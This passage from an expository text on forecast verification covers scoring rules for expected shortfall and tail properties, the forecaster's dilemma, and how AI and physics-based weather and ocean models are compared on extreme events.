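Expected shortfall is harder to score than a quantile because it has no consistent score, meaning one whose average is lowest when the reported value is the true one. Suppose one model's errors are always 10 megawatts, and another's are 0 in 99.5% of cases and 20 in the rest. Both have a 99% expected shortfall of 10. If the two sets of errors are mixed in equal parts, the worst 1% is a quarter 20s and three quarters 10s, so the expected shortfall is 12.5. A consistent score would give a report of 10 the lowest average on each set, and therefore on the mixture too, where the true value is 12.5. *Order-Sensitivity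 and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) lists the variance and the mode as having the same defect.

The way out, which Fissler and Ziegel proved in 2016, is to ask for VaR and expected shortfall together. One suitable score for an error of size a, a reported VaR of v and a reported expected shortfall of s is

[v + max(a − v, 0) / (1 − p)] / s + ln s

The average of the square bracket is the total that Rockafellar and Uryasev minimise, so the best v is the true VaR. With that v, the average score is ES/s + ln s, where ES is the true expected shortfall, and it is lowest when s equals ES. For the twenty daily errors at the start, the true VaR and expected shortfall at 90% are 9 and 19, and reporting them gives an average score of 3.94. Reporting an expected shortfall of 10 raises the score to 4.20, and reporting 30 raises it to 4.03. Kou and Peng instead favour median shortfall, partly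 because they prove that, among measures that satisfy a set of economic axioms, only median shortfall and the mean have a consistent score of their own.

For some properties of the tail, no such repair is possible. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, study quantities whose value for a mixture is the larger of the values for its parts. The largest possible error is one of them. If one model's errors never exceed 10 megawatts and another's can reach 1,000, any mixture of the two can reach 1,000. Suppose some score were lowest on average only for a report of the true limit. A report of 10 would then score lower on the first model's errors, and a report of 1,000 would score lower on the second's. The difference between their average scores changes steadily as the second model's share of the mixture grows, so at some share in between the two reports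 tie. But the limit of that mixture is 1,000, so a report of 1,000 should have the lower average score, which contradicts the tie.

The same problem affects measures of how quickly a power-law tail falls, and asking for further quantities, which helped with expected shortfall, doesn't help here. Even asking for the whole distribution helps little. If a forecaster replaces 0.1% of a correct distribution with one that has a far heavier tail, the expected score worsens by at most about 0.1% of the difference between the scores that the correct and heavy-tailed distributions would get on outcomes from the heavy-tailed one. The practical damage is limited because, as Brehmer and Strokorb point out, users mostly want a high quantile or an expected shortfall, and see the more extreme properties as tools for extrapolating to them. An analyst can still score a 99% limit, but can't use an average score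 to establish reliably which forecaster has the right tail shape.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Checking forecasts only on the days when something extreme happened, as people do when they ask who predicted a disaster, rewards exaggeration. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with a simulated outcome that has a predictable part with a variance of 1/3 and an unpredictable part with a variance of 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and forecasts it, while the extremist knows it too but adds 2.5 every time.

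| Forecast | MAE, all cases | MAE, top 5% of outcomes | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always zero | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster over all cases but the best on the highest outcomes. When the outcome is 2, the predictable part averages only 0.67, because most outcomes that high owe a lot to luck. The perfect forecast is then 1.33 too low on average, while the extremist's is 1.17 too high. A test on only the highest outcomes leaves out all the days when the extremist raises a false alarm. With the earlier exponential outcome, which averages 1, a forecaster judged by squared error on the 1% of days with the highest outcomes would score best by forecasting 5.61 every day.

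Lerch and colleagues found the same effect in forecasts of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Of four statistical models, one that lets its parameters and volatility drift over time had the best CRPS for both variables, one quarter and four quarters ahead. But when the test was restricted to roughly the 10% of quarters with the weakest growth, a simpler model with fixed parameters beat it. Scores restricted to high inflation made all four models look better four quarters ahead than for the current quarter, which makes no sense. The effect is strongest where outcomes are hard to predict. If the unpredictable part is small, the perfect forecast scores best even on extreme days.

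Error VaR and expected shortfall avoid this problem when the analyst calculates them over all days, because they select large errors instead of large outcomes, and a false alarm is also a large error. Selecting days on which the *forecast* was extreme is also safe, because a good forecast should be right on average on those days.

### AI weather models and record-breaking days

The dilemma explains part of a current dispute about whether AI weather models can handle extremes. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models (Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora) with ECMWF's physics-based model. The comparison used forecasts for all land outside Antarctica, made one to ten days ahead from 708 start times in 2022. An extreme was a temperature or wind speed that broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and month.

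The physics-based model tended to be best when only the cases in which a record was broken were scored, but the AI models were generally better on scores that emphasise the extreme range and count every case. The AI models forecast records too rarely, so misses made up most of their scores. The physics-based model forecast records more often and raised more false alarms.

One of the weighted scores splits the squared error at a threshold t and keeps the part above it:

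max(y − t, 0)² − max(x − t, 0)² − 2(y − x) × max(x − t, 0)

where x is the forecast and y the outcome. If both are above the threshold, this is the ordinary squared error, and if both are below, it is zero. Suppose the record is 35 °C. A forecast of 33 °C followed by 37 °C is a miss and scores 4. A forecast of 37 °C followed by 33 °C is a false alarm and scores 12. Scoring only the observed records would give 16 for the miss and leave out the false alarm.

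So this score isn't neutral either. It penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size, and like squared error it is consistent for the mean, which is what AI models trained on squared error are trained to predict. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) proposes a way around this. The analyst first turns each model's single forecasts into probabilities, using the relation between its past forecasts and the outcomes, and then scores the probabilities. This makes the models comparable, but it also corrects their systematic errors, so a model that always forecast 3 °C too low would not be penalised for it. Biegert and colleagues found that the differences between the models' scores came mainly from such correctable errors, and much less from how well the forecasts distinguished extreme cases from ordinary ones. The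 differences therefore matter less to a weather service that corrects its forecasts than to anyone who uses them uncorrected.

### Scoring probabilities in the tail

Forecasts that are probabilities from the start make the comparison simpler. The usual tail-weighted score for them is the threshold-weighted CRPS, the CRPS integral from before taken only over values above the threshold:

∫ (F(z) − O(z))² dz, for z from t upwards

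With the same 35 °C record and an actual temperature of 33 °C, an ensemble scores 3 if every member predicts 38 °C, 0.75 if half predict 38 °C and half 34 °C, and 0 if all predict 34 °C. False alarms therefore raise the score, and forecasting the true probabilities gives the lowest score on average. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018, far better than the extremist's 0.575. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) used this score to compare rainfall forecasts from an AI model and a high-resolution physics-based model.

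*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) applied it to heat over land in 2022. The paper compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, both raw and after a standard statistical correction. The first row of the table shows the improvement in Brier score over the raw physics-based ensemble, three days ahead. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 if a record occurred, 0 if not).

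| Record heat | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen | Physics, corrected | Physics, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score | 24% | 21% | 14% | – |
| Records that occurred per record forecast | 0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Records above every ensemble member | 9–17% | 11–21% | 9–16% | 39–45% |

The AI ensembles also had better threshold-weighted CRPS at every lead time and for every threshold from the 90% quantile up to records. This is strong evidence that AI models can forecast record heat, though it covers one year and one kind of extreme.

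The last row is a small example of the forecaster's dilemma. It counts only records that happened, and on those the corrected physics-based ensemble does as well as the AI models. But the ensemble predicted about 39% more records than occurred, and wide forecasts easily include the ones that do occur. The Brier score also counts false alarms, and on that score the ensemble is clearly worse than the AI models. The middle row checks tail calibration, which is whether extremes happen as often as forecast. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) develops such checks because average scores are so poor at distinguishing between forecasts with different tails.

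Wessel and colleagues argue that the earlier results against AI came from comparing different kinds of forecast. A model trained to minimize squared error predicts the mean of the possible outcomes, which is milder than a record, while ECMWF's main physics-based forecast predicts one possible course of the weather. On record days, that single forecast was above the mean of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80% of cases and had a much smaller error.

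The argument is right about what the models aim at, but it can't fully explain that figure. If the single forecast were just another random member of the ensemble, its chance deviations would be unrelated to those of the real weather, so it would fall below the ensemble mean about as often as above it, even on record days. A systematic difference is more likely. The raw ensemble seems to run too cool, since temperatures ended up above all its members far more often than below them. Somebody who relied on a single-forecast AI model for a heat warning would still have missed records that the physics-based model caught, although the physics-based model also raised more false alarms.

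### Ocean forecasts

Tests that select cases by the outcome are still common. In *A Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Based Ocean State Forecasts*, Zu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran three AI ocean models daily from January to April 2026 for the north-western Pacific, forecasting up to seven days ahead. They classed a sea surface temperature or sea level as extreme if the observed value was below the 10% or above the 90% quantile for the place and season. The RMSE was generally higher for these extremes than for all cases, and they conclude that overall figures can hide larger errors in the tails.

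A higher RMSE on observed extremes doesn't establish the conclusion, though it may be true. The perfect forecaster in the simulation has an RMSE of 0.82 on all cases and 1.46 on the top 5%, and no forecaster with the same information could do better overall. To find a defect, one would have to compare the models with such a forecaster or evaluate them on the days when they forecast an extreme.

The errors were also larger for unusually cold water than for unusually warm water. All three models ran too warm on average when Zu and colleagues checked them against floating sensors. This could explain the difference, because a warm bias makes forecasts look worse for cold extremes and better for warm ones. Bias doesn't explain the pattern for sea level, where errors were larger on the low side even though the models were too low on average.

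### When tail-weighted scores mislead

Tail-weighted scores are fair on average, but a short record can favour the wrong forecast. If no outcome in the record exceeds the threshold, any probability a forecaster gave to exceeding it worsens their score, so a forecaster who ruled it out wins. In one simulation, Lerch and colleagues drew 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution and compared a normal forecast with one that was half normal and half correct. As they raised the threshold, the Diebold–Mariano test with the threshold-weighted CRPS picked the better forecast less often and the normal one more often. Bauer's results for one-year VaR tests have the same cause.

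They also found that the weighted scores were not consistently better than ordinary ones at detecting the correct forecast. In the US growth and inflation data, the weighted score mostly restored the ranking by ordinary CRPS, but with weaker statistical significance. An analyst comparing models overall may therefore learn more from the ordinary score. The weighted score is useful when two models differ mainly in the tail and the record contains enough extreme outcomes.

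Redhead, Lee and colleagues (2026) raise different objections in *Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting*. They note that threshold-weighted scores can fail to single out the forecast that is correct within the chosen region, and that the CRPS is computed separately at each time step, so it can't detect whether large values come together. The first problem doesn't arise for a plain upper tail, because the integral is lowest only if the forecast gives the right probability of exceeding every value above the threshold. The second is serious for events such as long heatwaves, when high temperatures persist across time steps.

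Their alternative treats whole paths of a series as the outcome, merges all the unimportant paths into a single point, and compares the forecast and actual distributions of the rest. An analyst can define the important paths by the decision, for example as those where total load exceeds a capacity limit. Redhead and colleagues tested how closely various scores' rankings of forecasting models matched the models' usefulness, where 1 is perfect agreement. For dividing money between currencies, their decision-based score reached 0.85 and CRPS 0.55. For planning the capacity of a cloud computing system, their score reached only 0.42, compared with 0.78 for ordinary quantile loss. Both scores ranked the best model first in all 20 trials of the capacity task, but quantile loss, which is older and simpler, ranked the other models better.
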